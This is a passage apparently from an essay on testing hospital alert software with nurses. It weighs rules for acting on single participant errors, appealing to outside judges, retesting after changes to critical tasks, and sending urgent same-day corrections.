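Another rule, for critical tasks, is that the developer has to act on any participant error that could cause serious harm, unless the developer has better observations of its own. This can lead to overreaction. Suppose one nurse in 15 closes the wrong patient's alert, and the developer adds a confirmation box to every alert. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the box may be unnecessary. But every nurse now has to click through it many times a day and will probably soon stop reading it.

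Ignoring such errors would be worse. Law notes that some usability specialists discard problems that only one user had, because they may be false alarms. In Law's own study, that would have meant discarding 38 of the 81 problems. It is better to investigate the cause of a single error and change the procedure if the same cause could affect other people, as it could if two patients' names looked alike on the screen. This rule also gives the developer an incentive to classify fewer tasks as critical, which is another reason to show nurses the list before the test.

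The two sides could also take their dispute to an outside judge, such as a clinical safety specialist who works for neither and has no stake in the launch or the test. But she may know little about the software or the ward, and has to rely on what each side tells her. She may also be tempted to choose a compromise that doesn't fix the problem. Keeping the confusing step and printing it in bold would look fair, for example, but nurses would probably still close the alert. The judge should therefore be able to ask for a further test or a run on old records before deciding.

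A rule requiring a new test after every change addresses the separate problem that fixes often fail. The FDA already expects new data when a manufacturer changes a device because of a serious use error, and Law's results suggest this is wise. But under such a rule, a developer may leave a misspelt label alone because correcting it would mean recruiting another 15 nurses. The rule should therefore apply only to changes that affect critical tasks. The new test needs new participants, since people who remember the first version may cope with a fault that would still confuse a newcomer.

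An engineer should also check each changed step against the system before the nurses see it, because a retest alone would not have revealed the harm of deleting the sepsis step. Recording the reason for every step would help keep later editors from deleting one that seems pointless.

For the sepsis page, a combination would work best. On critical tasks, the test finding should stand unless the developer has better observations. On other tasks, the developer can refuse a change if it gives reasons that hospitals can read. An outside judge is needed only when the two sides disagree about what the evidence shows. If they agree on the evidence but not on whether the risk is acceptable, the hospital can decline to use the system.

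None of these rules should delay an urgent warning. If nurses on a real ward find that a step is dangerous, the developer should send a correction the same day, before anyone has tested it. But a correction can fail too, as the FAA's expanded procedure apparently did after the Lion Air crash. So the developer should set a date for testing the correction, and until then the hospital should add another safeguard, such as having a second nurse check on every patient with a recent alert.
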